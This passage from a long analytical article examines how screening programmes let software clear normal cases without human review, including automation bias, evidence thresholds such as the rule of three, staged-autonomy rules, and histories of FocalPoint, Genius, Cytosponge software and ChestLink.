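In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer that agreed with wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led a participant to correct a mistake. Nobody repeated the task without the software, so some of the 38 answers might have changed even without the advice. On average, estimates were still more accurate with the software than without it.

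Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. The average error in them was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that participants relied more on the software when hurried. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is different from a long day with too many slides.

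A lung pathology trial shows how easy it is to overestimate automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without software, four weeks apart. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

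Those 12 are 10% of the readings with wrong advice but only 0.2% of all assisted readings. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent share of all assisted readings was 7%, partly because their software made substantial errors on about half of the images. The harm from automation bias therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

Even if software rarely leads a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the consequences can be serious. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without software. They recognised 89% of invasive cancers with it and 83% without it. But in five of the 312 assisted readings of cancers, a pathologist missed a cancer they had found alone, after the software gave wrong advice. The software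 had marked its confidence as low in all five, and the less experienced pathologists made the worst mistakes by following it.

A machine that clears some cases may also influence how people read the rest if they can see its ranking. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that software had tagged as normal. This saves time when the tag is right, but it weakens the human check when the tag is wrong and the patient most needs that check. A laboratory could hide the ranking until the first reading is complete, but readers would then do that reading without any help the ranking might give.

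### Losing the skill to read alone

Relying on a machine might also make people worse at working without one. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall.

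Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

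Neither study tested clearing, which removes mainly obvious normal cases and leaves readers nearly all the abnormal ones to practise on. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of how cancers spread along nerves, argues that pathologists could lose their skill with subtle cases if software did the routine screening, and would then be less able to notice the software's errors. This loss of skill seems much more likely where a machine clears most cases than where it clears a quarter.

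## How much evidence would justify a higher limit?

If a programme checks 3,000 cleared cases and finds no missed disease, its staff can be fairly confident that the miss rate among cleared cases is below 1 in 1,000. They have to check 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. These are minimums, and most programmes would need to check several times as many.

### Three divided by n

A perfect check of $n$ cleared cases with a miss rate of $m$ finds no misses with probability $(1-m)^n$, or roughly $e^{-mn}$, by the earlier formula for rescreening. That probability falls to 5% when $mn$ is about 3, so if the check finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about $3/n$.

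Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

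One miss raises the bound to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. In the Manchester trial, which included more than 73,000 women, FocalPoint cleared about 3,740 routine slides, two of them from women with CIN2+. Even if the trial's doctors found every case of CIN2+, these results can only rule out a miss rate above 1.7 per 1,000 routine slides.

A good machine can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 cases has a 78% chance of containing at least one miss. To have an 80% chance of showing that the machine's rate is below 1 per 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 19,000 checked cases. With 3,000, the chance would be the same only if the true rate were about 1 in 13,000.

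### What raises the number

As with rescreening, a check that detects only some of the missed disease needs a larger sample, and the share it detects can be very low.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 British women. They counted cancers for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The software caught 91% of the 876 cancers that screening found at the time, but only 54% of all 2,001 cancers found by the end of the 39 months.

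These figures imply that the software missed about 920 cancers, and that human readers had found only about 76 of those at the first screening. Using the readers' verdict as the reference standard would therefore have revealed only about one in twelve of the software's misses. If the same were true of software that clears cases without human review, ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 36,000 cases. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the cancers found later had not yet formed or were not visible on the first mammogram.

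The evidence needed also depends on whether the standard is a fixed miss rate or a comparison with human readers. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) reports that the measured sensitivity of a device for clearing mammograms fell as the follow-up got longer. But the device's effect on the radiologists' sensitivity stayed slight throughout, presumably because they had missed most of the later cancers too. A programme that only needs to measure the extra disease missed because of the machine can therefore get a useful answer sooner.

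The rule of three applies separately to each subgroup. If a group makes up 5% of cleared cases, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of its members, enough to rule out only a miss rate above 20 per 1,000. Even Kelly and colleagues' study included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, about 20 of whom would have had cancer if their risk was average. The software's sensitivity in this group could have equalled the first human reader's or been as much as 16 percentage points lower. A programme can save work by sampling more cases from small groups, but it has to know in advance which groups matter.

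Repeating a test until the machine passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose a machine misses exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, and its manufacturer checks a fresh batch of 3,000 every few months until one batch contains no misses. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no misses, but the chance that at least one of ten batches will contain none is 40%. To keep the overall chance across ten batches at 5%, the manufacturer would have to check about 5,300 cases in each.

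Testing several thresholds and choosing the one that clears the most cases causes a similar problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) provides a mathematical guarantee that holds even if an organisation uses the same pilot data to approve candidate rules and to choose among them.

If $m$ is the miss rate to rule out, $r$ the share of missed disease that the check recognises, and $k$ the number of looks, the number of cases needed without a single miss is about

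$$n = \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{m\,r}$$

| To rule out 1 miss in 1,000 | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect check, one look | 3,000 |
| Perfect check, up to ten looks | 5,300 per look |
| Check recognises half of missed disease, one look | 6,000 |
| Check recognises half, up to ten looks | 10,600 per look |
| The same, for a subgroup that makes up 5% of cleared cases, sampled at random | 212,000 per look |

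### Which cases supply the evidence

Evidence for raising a limit is much easier to collect than evidence that the present limit is safe. When a machine is allowed to clear a quarter of cases, people still read the ones just above the threshold, which are the ones it would clear next if the limit rose.

In the earlier example of a programme with 100,000 cases, the second quarter contained 60 diseased cases. If readers recognise 80% of them, they find 48 in their ordinary work. From those 48, the programme can estimate that a higher limit would miss between 1.4 and 2.5 diseased cases per 1,000 that readers would have found. This estimate requires no extra reading, as long as the programme records the machine's scores and hides them from the readers.

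The estimate assumes that people will read the remaining cases as they did before. Retrospective simulations of clearing depend on this assumption, which *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* calls the assumption of consistent behaviour.

Unless the programme samples the quarter of cases that the machine has cleared or follows those patients, it learns nothing about the 20 diseased cases among them. Without these checks, raising the limit to half also stops it from learning about the second quarter, so each increase removes the evidence that could show it was a mistake.

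Follow-up can fill the gap, but it takes years. The women in Kelly and colleagues' study had their mammograms in 2015 and 2016, and the results came out in 2026. By the time such results are available, a clinic may well be using different software.

A programme could instead take a random 5% of the cases that qualify for clearing and leave them in the ordinary queue, without telling readers which ones they are. At 25,000 qualifying cases a year, checking 3,000 this way would take almost two and a half years.

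### When the software, the scanner or the patients change

Evidence about one version of the software may not apply to the next, and even unchanged software can behave differently on new images. Kelly and colleagues found that their software would have recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer.

The researchers also ran the software in shadow mode in London, where it processed live cases while people still made every decision. They had set the threshold using images from 2016, and it was no longer suitable by 2023. The software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, which lowered the software's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

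The old evidence about the software's threshold no longer held, although the software still ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones as well as it had on the old images, at least for cancers found at that screening. The change was easy to notice because the software flagged too many women. Software that clears cases would produce no extra recalls if it became too lenient, and Kelly and colleagues found so much variation from week to week that they considered drift hard to detect.

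After a software update, a programme can avoid collecting all its evidence again by running the new version on archived cases with known outcomes and examining those that the new version clears but the old one would have sent to a person. If each version clears 25,000 archived cases, and 23,000 of those are cleared by both, only 2,000 are newly cleared. But testing on an archive can't show how the software handles a new scanner or new patients, and the more versions a manufacturer tests on the same archive, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance.

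*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating any change to a model, its instructions or its rules as a new version, and identifying everything that depends on it before release. It also argues that success in shadow mode does not by itself justify letting software influence care. The paper describes a design for these controls but does not test it.

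### Rules for promotion and demotion

NeoPath's plan for the AutoPap did not specify how much clinical data each increase would need. Several proposals from 2026 are more precise about when software should gain or lose autonomy.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an entry test for software that takes a patient's history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. A hospital assembles up to 300 past cases and decides beforehand to accept half of the diagnoses without review. The software scores how well the evidence in each case supports a diagnosis, and the hospital sets a threshold score so that the top-scoring half passes.

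The hospital then counts the correct diagnoses among the accepted cases and calculates a 95% lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the true share that are correct. If the bound is at least 95%, the software may handle such cases alone. If not, the software repeats each consultation five times, and the hospital tests the diagnoses that the runs agree on. If these also fail, doctors review every case.

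With 150 accepted cases, this rule allows three wrong diagnoses. At a target of 98%, it would allow none, which partly explains why the software missed that target in more than 85% of simulations. A screening programme that required 99.9% of cleared cases to be healthy would need about 2,700 accepted cases without an error.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,605 past cases, repeatedly splitting them at random into one set for the entry test and another for checking the result. On 551 cases of common acute illness, the software nearly always passed, and about 99% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. On 274 cases from nine specialties, it never passed, even with a target of 90%. When the researchers searched for the threshold that accepted the most cases instead of fixing the share in advance, the results held up much less well on the second set. No patient's care depended on the software,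 and in the simulated consultations the same language model played both patient and doctor and marked the answers.

In Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion depends on how often people correct the software. For each skill, the system calculates the share of corrected outputs in successive fixed-size windows. The software may move up a level if this share is below a set ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, and if a person authorises the move. Where a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. The system automatically demotes the software when corrections exceed a limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar.

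Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and recommend planting test cases, as some Welsh laboratories did. But their rule also gives the weakest signal for demotion at the highest level of autonomy, where people step in only for exceptions. The correction rate can fall there simply because they see fewer outputs.

The pilot involved no patients. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and one language model scored another's answers. It tested whether the system could detect and repair a drop in quality after the topic changed, but it did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

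*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on reducing autonomy. It describes a system that supervises software for coordinating care, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing home. The software starts in shadow mode, moves to actions that a person must approve, and may eventually carry out low-risk administrative tasks alone. An automatic "circuit breaker" lowers the software's level of autonomy when monitored signals get worse.

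The breaker reacts within seconds to a single failure, such as an undelivered message. To detect slower changes, it adds up small departures from the baseline recorded in shadow mode, so a lasting shift triggers it but an isolated outlier does not. It also reacts if the supervising system starts approving everything. When the hospital changes the model, it has to measure the baseline again.

Wu and colleagues tested the supervising system by deliberately introducing faults into synthetic and past patient records. It caught 91% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87% of 500 in the real ones, and the breaker acted in less than a thousandth of a second. The tests show that the breaker works, but not that it would trip at the right time in a hospital. No patient's care depended on it, and a trial at Duke University is still only planned. A similar breaker on a clearing machine could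 react quickly to a sudden change in scores, but it could respond to missed cancers only after sampling or follow-up had found them.

Staged autonomy is already in use outside diagnosis. The company Doctronic has offered AI prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone, except for cases it refers to a clinician. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence bound, 250 requests without a serious error rule out only an error rate above 1.2%, and 1,250 rule out a rate above 0.24%.

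After about three months, a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Between January and September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and the head of the office told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had so far been overly cautious. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires reporting only of adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

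A promotion rule can't determine how much harm is acceptable. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) bases promotion on human sign-off and evidence such as override rates and incident reports, but explicitly leaves the threshold to each field.

### Easy cases and the cost of waiting

Rules of this kind can reward software for handling easy cases. Qiu and colleagues' data include 181 patients with liver cancer, 156 of whom had the more common of two types. The software accepted half of the cases and diagnosed 98.9% of those correctly, but every accepted patient had the common type. When the researchers added patients until 37% had the rarer type, accuracy among the accepted cases fell to 88%.

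A machine that clears cases without human review is meant to pick out the easy ones. A good record on those cases is a reason to let it keep clearing them, but a poor reason to let it clear harder ones, because the miss rate rises as the ranking moves from easier to harder cases.

The rules also give more weight to errors that appear quickly. Reviewers can correct a wrong diagnosis the same day, while a missed cancer may take years to show. Waiting for complete follow-up before every increase would make increases very slow. A sensible compromise is to make each increase provisional, keep sampling the newly cleared cases, and reverse the increase if the sample or later follow-up shows too many misses.

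Waiting to raise the limit can also harm patients, since human readers miss disease too. Kelly and colleagues' software flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings, and in London it typically finished reading 18 minutes after the mammogram, compared with two days for the first human reader. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reported that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers when they used software, without more recalls, although they chose when to use it. Both results are good arguments for adopting software soon, but the software was used or tested as an extra reader, so the results don't support leaving more mammograms without a human reader.

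The case for a higher limit is stronger where images would otherwise go unread. In the example, raising the limit from a quarter to a half saves 25,000 readings but misses the 48 diseased cases that people would have found. If readers spend the saved time on 25,000 cases that would otherwise go unread, and 10 in every 1,000 of those are diseased, they find about 200 diseased cases. Without such a backlog, the programme saves work but finds 48 fewer diseased cases. If there is a backlog, software that only sorts the queue could provide much of the same benefit, because readers could start with the most suspicious cases and still read the others if they had time.

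Too strict a standard can also use up the time that clearing cases by machine is meant to save. If the programme has to recheck cleared cases, showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 extra readings, which is more than the 25,000 readings it would save in a year by raising the limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes at least 3,000. Human readers don't meet the stricter standard. In Wales, doctors found precancer within three years in 3.7 of every 1,000 women whose slides people had called negative. People would probably do better on the easiest slides, so a fair standard for the machine is a rate somewhere below 3.7 in 1,000.

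## How much does pathology leave to the machine today?

Pathology still leaves very little to the machine. In the United States, FocalPoint was never allowed to clear more than 25% of slides without human review, and its main rivals choose images for a person to judge instead of clearing cases. In a Chinese screening programme, software rated about 92% of slides normal, but people still looked briefly at each one.

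### The limit that never rose

NeoPath had planned to improve the AutoPap's software, confirm each improvement with clinical data and then obtain a higher limit. After the 1999 merger, its successor TriPath instead asked the FDA for permission to use the machine on slides made from cells suspended in liquid, according to The Gray Sheet's *TriPath Imaging, Inc*. A former employee questioned the AutoPap's use on such slides. The FDA said it would not approve a related TriPath device until it had investigated, but it had approved that device by the end of May 2001, according to The Gray Sheet's *TriPath Imaging's PREPmate*.

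The agency extended the AutoPap's approval to liquid-based slides the same year. The terms, which PubAnnotation reproduces, kept the 25% limit and the 15% minimum for second readings.

The FDA's entry for the machine, *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1995), lists 24 supplements to the original approval. The FDA approved new software in 2011 and alternative circuit boards in 2021. The last supplement listed, which the FDA accepted in July 2022, concerns a new supplier for one component. BD still gave the limit on unread slides as 25% in its manual of March 2022, so none of the earlier supplements had raised it. On its product page, BD still lets laboratories choose to leave up to 25% of slides unread.

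A higher limit alone would have made little difference to some American laboratories, because they were not reaching the existing one. In 2006, Titus found that the machine cleared about 20% of slides at both Kaiser's laboratory in northern California and Massachusetts General Hospital. At a third laboratory, it cleared about 18% with high-risk slides excluded and would have cleared 23–24% had they been included. In most batches, the score threshold probably restricted the number of slides cleared before the limit did. To clear many more slides, these laboratories would also have needed a more lenient threshold, and the manufacturer would have had to show that the additional slides were safe to leave unread.

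Laboratories valued even this limited clearing. Gene Pawlick, who ran Kaiser's laboratory, called it "a godsend" during a shortage of cytotechnologists. David Wilbur, one of the AutoPap trial's investigators and by then head of cytopathology at Massachusetts General, pointed out that a slide nobody reads cannot cause a false alarm. He argued that false alarms are the main error human reading adds in a very low-risk group.

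Titus also reports that many European laboratories let the machine clear up to 50% of slides, but gives no figures on the disease they missed, so the practice doesn't show that 50% was safe. England kept to 25% and gave every cleared slide a rapid review. The health service's screening authorities approved machine clearing after the Manchester trial, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies All Clear Samples*. Wales ran the CAESAR study before introducing machine clearing into its routine programme, but it is unclear how widely laboratories there then used it.

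### Fewer slides to clear

HPV testing then removed the need for most of the slides. England made it the first test in cervical screening in December 2019, according to Hologic (2023), and laboratories there now examine cells only from women who test positive for the virus.

In Geneva, about 9% of women carried HPV. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women and takes smears only from those who test positive has about 9,000 slides to read. A machine that clears a quarter of them saves 2,250 first readings, compared with 25,000 when every woman has a smear. These 9,000 slides also come from women at higher risk, and the Geneva results suggest that a low score is much less reassuring after a positive HPV test.

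The HPV test removes the need for a person to read about nine in ten women's samples, far more than FocalPoint did. It detects the virus, whereas FocalPoint looks for the same cell changes as a cytotechnologist.

William Tench, a pathologist who used the AutoPap at a Californian hospital, told Titus in 2006 that he expected "a huge migration" to molecular tests within five to ten years. Disputes over insurance contracts had cut his own laboratory's volume from at least 35,000 smears a year to fewer than 7,000, and he doubted that the laboratory could keep paying for the machine's maintenance. A clearing machine has to process many slides to be worth its cost, and HPV testing reduces the number of slides wherever it is the first test.

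FocalPoint was still around in 2018, when BD issued a notice correcting a temperature label on 1,063 units in the United States and seven other countries, according to the FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018). That figure includes the microscope stations where people review slides, so fewer than 1,063 machines could clear slides.

### Machines that choose what people see

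The ThinPrep Imaging System, which became FocalPoint's main rival, uses a special stain to measure the DNA in each cell nucleus and directs a cytotechnologist to selected areas of the slide. The FDA's *ThinPrep Imaging System* (2003) describes the system's purpose as assisting in primary screening, and the system cannot clear a slide on its own.

BD adopted the same approach in 2008 with FocalPoint GS, whose intended use does not include clearing slides. BD (2024) has since announced a partnership with Techcyte on software that guides people through digital images of whole slides. According to Techcyte, one European laboratory, Cytolab, has replaced its mix of manual and FocalPoint-supported screening with Techcyte's digital system.

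Image-guided reading was easier to sell than clearing a quarter of slides. It saved laboratories more work and, because a person was involved in every case, they did not have to defend leaving slides unread. Yet in the Manchester trial, it missed much more disease than clearing did.

The newest system of this kind is Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System. It photographs the whole slide, which may hold 100,000 cells, and a neural network selects 30 images of single cells or clusters for a first look. The reviewer can request up to 30 more. The images appear in a gallery whose first rows give priority to abnormal cells. The reviewer must look at the entire gallery, can zoom into the rest of the slide, and returns to the microscope if still unsure. The software is locked, so it does not learn from the slides it processes.

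The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports the main study, which covered 1,994 slides from four American laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist read the same slides by hand, with the ThinPrep Imaging System and with Genius, waiting at least two weeks between rounds. A separate panel of experts also examined slides to set the reference standard.

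| Result counted as abnormal | Sensitivity: manual | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius | Specificity: manual | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS or worse | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Possible high-grade lesion or worse | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
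| High-grade lesion or worse | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

With Genius, readers recognised 7.5 percentage points more of the high-grade lesions and cancers than they did by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. The gain came from grading abnormal slides correctly, not from noticing slides that would otherwise have passed as normal. Readers called 23 of 762 high-grade readings normal with Genius and the same number by hand. For cancers, the figures were four of 96 with Genius and one of 96 by hand, too few to show a difference. Genius did reduce the number of milder abnormalities that readers called normal.

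Results also differed widely between laboratories. At one, readers recognised 54% of high-grade lesions and cancers when working by hand and 84% with Genius. At another, sensitivity fell from 87% by hand to 77% with Genius. Excluding the first laboratory reduces the overall gain from 7.5 percentage points to 0.6. The teams always used Genius last, after seeing each slide twice, so they may have remembered some slides.

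The study does not test whether Genius could clear slides, but a smaller experiment in the same document provides some evidence. Three cytotechnologists reviewed galleries from 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times, and found at least one image they judged abnormal in every gallery. For five normal slides, they found one in only 16% of readings. A gallery without abnormal images might therefore be a reason to clear a slide. However, by the rule of three, 30 abnormal slides without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate as high as 10%.

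There is also little evidence on how these systems affect a whole screening service. The IBMS, the British professional body for biomedical scientists, notes that a model of how much staff time digital reading could save assumes that digital reading is as accurate as existing methods. The IBMS wants controlled introductions in several laboratories first.

### A quick look at 92% of slides

The Chinese programme came much closer to clearing slides. It screened about 700,000 women in Hubei province in 2017 and 2018 (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*). Rural China had too few cytologists to read so many slides in full.

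The software gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 and combines these into a score for the slide:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-m} S_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-m}}$$

Here $S_m$ is the score of the $m$th cell. If the cells run from most to least suspicious, which seems to be the intended order, the top cell gets 63% of the weight in the slide's score and the top three get 95%. This weighting suits a disease that may show in only a few cells among thousands. One cell with a score of 1 is enough to take the slide above 0.5, roughly the boundary between normal and abnormal, but one with a score of 0.7 is not if all the others are entirely normal.

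The software rated 4.9% of slides abnormal and 3.3% unsatisfactory. Cytotechnicians classified the abnormal slides and gave the remaining 643,000 or so only a rapid review. A person still looked at these slides, so they were not strictly cleared cases. But the software's ratings determined which slides got a full reading, and the share that did not get one was almost four times FocalPoint's limit.

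As a check, cytologists fully re-read a random sample of 63,811 slides that the software had classified as normal, without knowing its result. They agreed on 99.1% and called 578 abnormal, mostly with the mildest changes. If the other slides classified as normal were similar, about 5,800 women in the whole programme had a "normal" slide that a cytologist would have called abnormal.

Biopsies are a better guide to how many of these women were ill, but Bao and colleagues' counts imply that only 24 of the 578 women had one, and it showed severe precancer in one of them. Women with two normal readings did not have biopsies. The programme therefore shows that the software and the cytologists usually agreed, but not how much disease was among the slides that got only a quick look.

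Bao and colleagues also report that software-assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading, finding 90.1% of known CIN2+ compared with 84.3%. This comparison is biased in the software's favour because the cytologists re-read every slide it had called abnormal but only a tenth of those it had called normal. The study was therefore much less likely to detect disease that the software had missed than disease that the cytologists had missed. The cytologists called 23 women with CIN2+ normal, and the software called one normal. Multiplying that one case by ten to account for the sampling still leaves the software ahead, but an estimate from a single case is very uncertain, and the true number could be above 50.

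The manufacturer's laboratory ran the software, employed the cytologists who checked it and made the first diagnosis from the biopsies. Several of Bao's co-authors worked there. Pathologists from university hospitals reviewed the results, which was a useful outside check, but an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison before any programme drops the quick look.

### Sorting samples from the oesophagus

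Software for another screening test would go further by also reporting some abnormal results on its own. The test, Cytosponge, screens for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a capsule on a string. The capsule dissolves in the stomach and releases a small sponge, which collects cells as a nurse or doctor pulls it out.

A pathologist then has to decide whether the sponge reached the stomach and whether the sample contains goblet cells, the sign of Barrett's oesophagus. The software's developers trained it to make both judgements, each with a degree of confidence, and combined the results into eight classes. Three classes, in which the sample was doubtful or the goblet cells were few, went to a pathologist, and the software handled the other five alone.

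On 525 patients from a British trial, the developers compared three ways of working:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients the pathologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist alone | 81.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Software alone | 72.6% | 93.1% | 0% |
| Software, with doubtful classes sent to a pathologist | 82.5% | 92.7% | about 34% |

The software was clearly worse than a pathologist when it had to decide every case, but not when it could leave the difficult ones to a pathologist. This is good evidence for delegating cases selectively, although half of these patients had Barrett's oesophagus, compared with perhaps 3–8% of the people who would take the test in practice.

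The developers therefore tried the same settings on 1,519 patients from general practices. The software would have handled 57% of them alone. It would have found six patients with Barrett's oesophagus whom the pathologist had missed, and wrongly cleared one whom the pathologist had caught. It would also have sent 19 more people for an endoscopy, an examination of the gullet with a camera. An endoscopy would correct a false alarm, but no such check follows a false "normal". Most patients with negative results never had an endoscopy, so both the software and the pathologist probably missed more cases than the study counted. The software was tested on stored slides, and its results did not affect any patient's care.

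### Should software report normal biopsies?

Jia and colleagues make the general case for letting software decide some pathology cases alone. They argue that constant human supervision adds to the work of overstretched staff and can turn a clinician into a "liability sink", who takes the blame for the software's mistakes without understanding it well enough to catch them. If the software decides a case alone, the clinician is no longer a nominal safeguard.

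They propose six criteria for delegating a case and apply them to COBIx, the tool for bowel biopsies:

| Criterion | How it would apply to COBIx |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Only biopsies of the large bowel from adults, with one standard stain |
| Clinical context | A pathologist reads the biopsy if the endoscopist saw something abnormal or the patient has had a transplant |
| Importance of the decision | A pathologist reads every biopsy that the software calls abnormal, even if only a small area looks dangerous |
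| Software's confidence | A pathologist reads every case in which the software is unsure |
| Software's known weaknesses | A pathologist reads the biopsy if a doctor suspects a condition that the software tends to miss |
| People's known weaknesses | Not used, because pathologists' errors with these biopsies follow no clear pattern |

The rule about the endoscopist is the best of these because it checks the software against a separate observation. It resembles the HPV test in Geneva, which divided low-scoring slides into two groups with very different risks. But it doesn't help with diseases that leave the bowel looking normal to the endoscopist. In microscopic colitis, for example, the inflammation usually shows only in the biopsy, so the patient would depend on the software alone to detect it.

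The savings would also be modest. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30–40% of those biopsies are normal. Even if COBIx cleared every normal one, it would remove only 3–4% of a laboratory's samples, and probably a smaller share of its work because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, normal cases are usually the quickest to read. They also worry that trainees would see too few normal samples to learn what normal looks like, and might diagnose disease too often.

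They describe this workflow but do not test it. Two of them are shareholders in Histofy, the company behind the tool, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research has funded a study of the tool at several sites. They also state that regulators have approved no device for autonomous use, which is true only if the AutoPap does not count as AI. Its history would have helped their argument because it shows that a regulator can approve clearing under fixed conditions.

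Professional advice in 2026 is more cautious. In an interview in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), Nathan Silberman, lead author of new recommendations from the Digital Pathology Association, says that pathologists' oversight must remain central. He also says that software that draws diagnostic conclusions on its own needs a different level of evidence from software that only highlights areas of interest.

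Under the recommendations, laboratories should test the scanner and the software separately. Scanners differ in colour, focus and resolution, and software trained on images from one may be less accurate on images from another. Allerton writes that many hospitals use AI tools without confirming that anyone has validated them for their scanners. To keep the work manageable, the recommendations allow a laboratory with two scanners to show that the software gives consistent results on both, instead of repeating the full validation for each.

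That is a reasonable compromise for software that assists a pathologist, but high overall agreement is not enough for software that clears cases without human review. Suppose clearing software gives the same verdict on an old and a new scanner for 99% of 100,000 slides. The other 1,000 could all be slides that it would send to a person on the old scanner but clears on the new one. A laboratory would need people to read those 1,000 slides before letting the software clear cases on the new scanner.

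## How is autonomy introduced in chest X-ray reporting?

Hospitals are meant to introduce ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, in three stages. The program first sorts the hospital's old X-rays, then works on new ones that radiologists still read, and finally reports some X-rays on its own. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification for this use in March 2022, the first for autonomous reporting of medical images. Several hospitals that have tested the software have not moved on to the last stage.

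### From old films to unread ones

ChestLink looks for 75 kinds of abnormality and reports a film only if it is highly confident that the film shows none of them. A radiologist reads the rest. Oxipit says it limited the software to films that any radiologist would call normal, because radiologists often disagree about subtle findings and know more about the patient than the image shows. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with the company since 2018. According to Oxipit's case study, the hospital first tried fully automated reports but found them premature because the software could not take the clinical context into account.

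In the first stage, the software analyses up to a couple of years of the hospital's films and compares its results with the written reports. Oxipit says this takes between three weeks and three months. The comparison shows what share of films the software could report alone, and the mismatches give an early indication of what it might miss.

In the second stage, the software runs in shadow mode. Staff from Oxipit and the hospital examine the cases where it disagrees with the radiologist's report and discuss them at regular audit meetings. Some disagreements turn out to be caused by typing errors in the report.

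Oxipit has also described a version of this stage in which the software writes preliminary reports. The Norwegian health trust Vestre Viken planned its pilot that way, according to Oxipit (2025). Because of automation bias, a radiologist's agreement with a preliminary report is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate readings.

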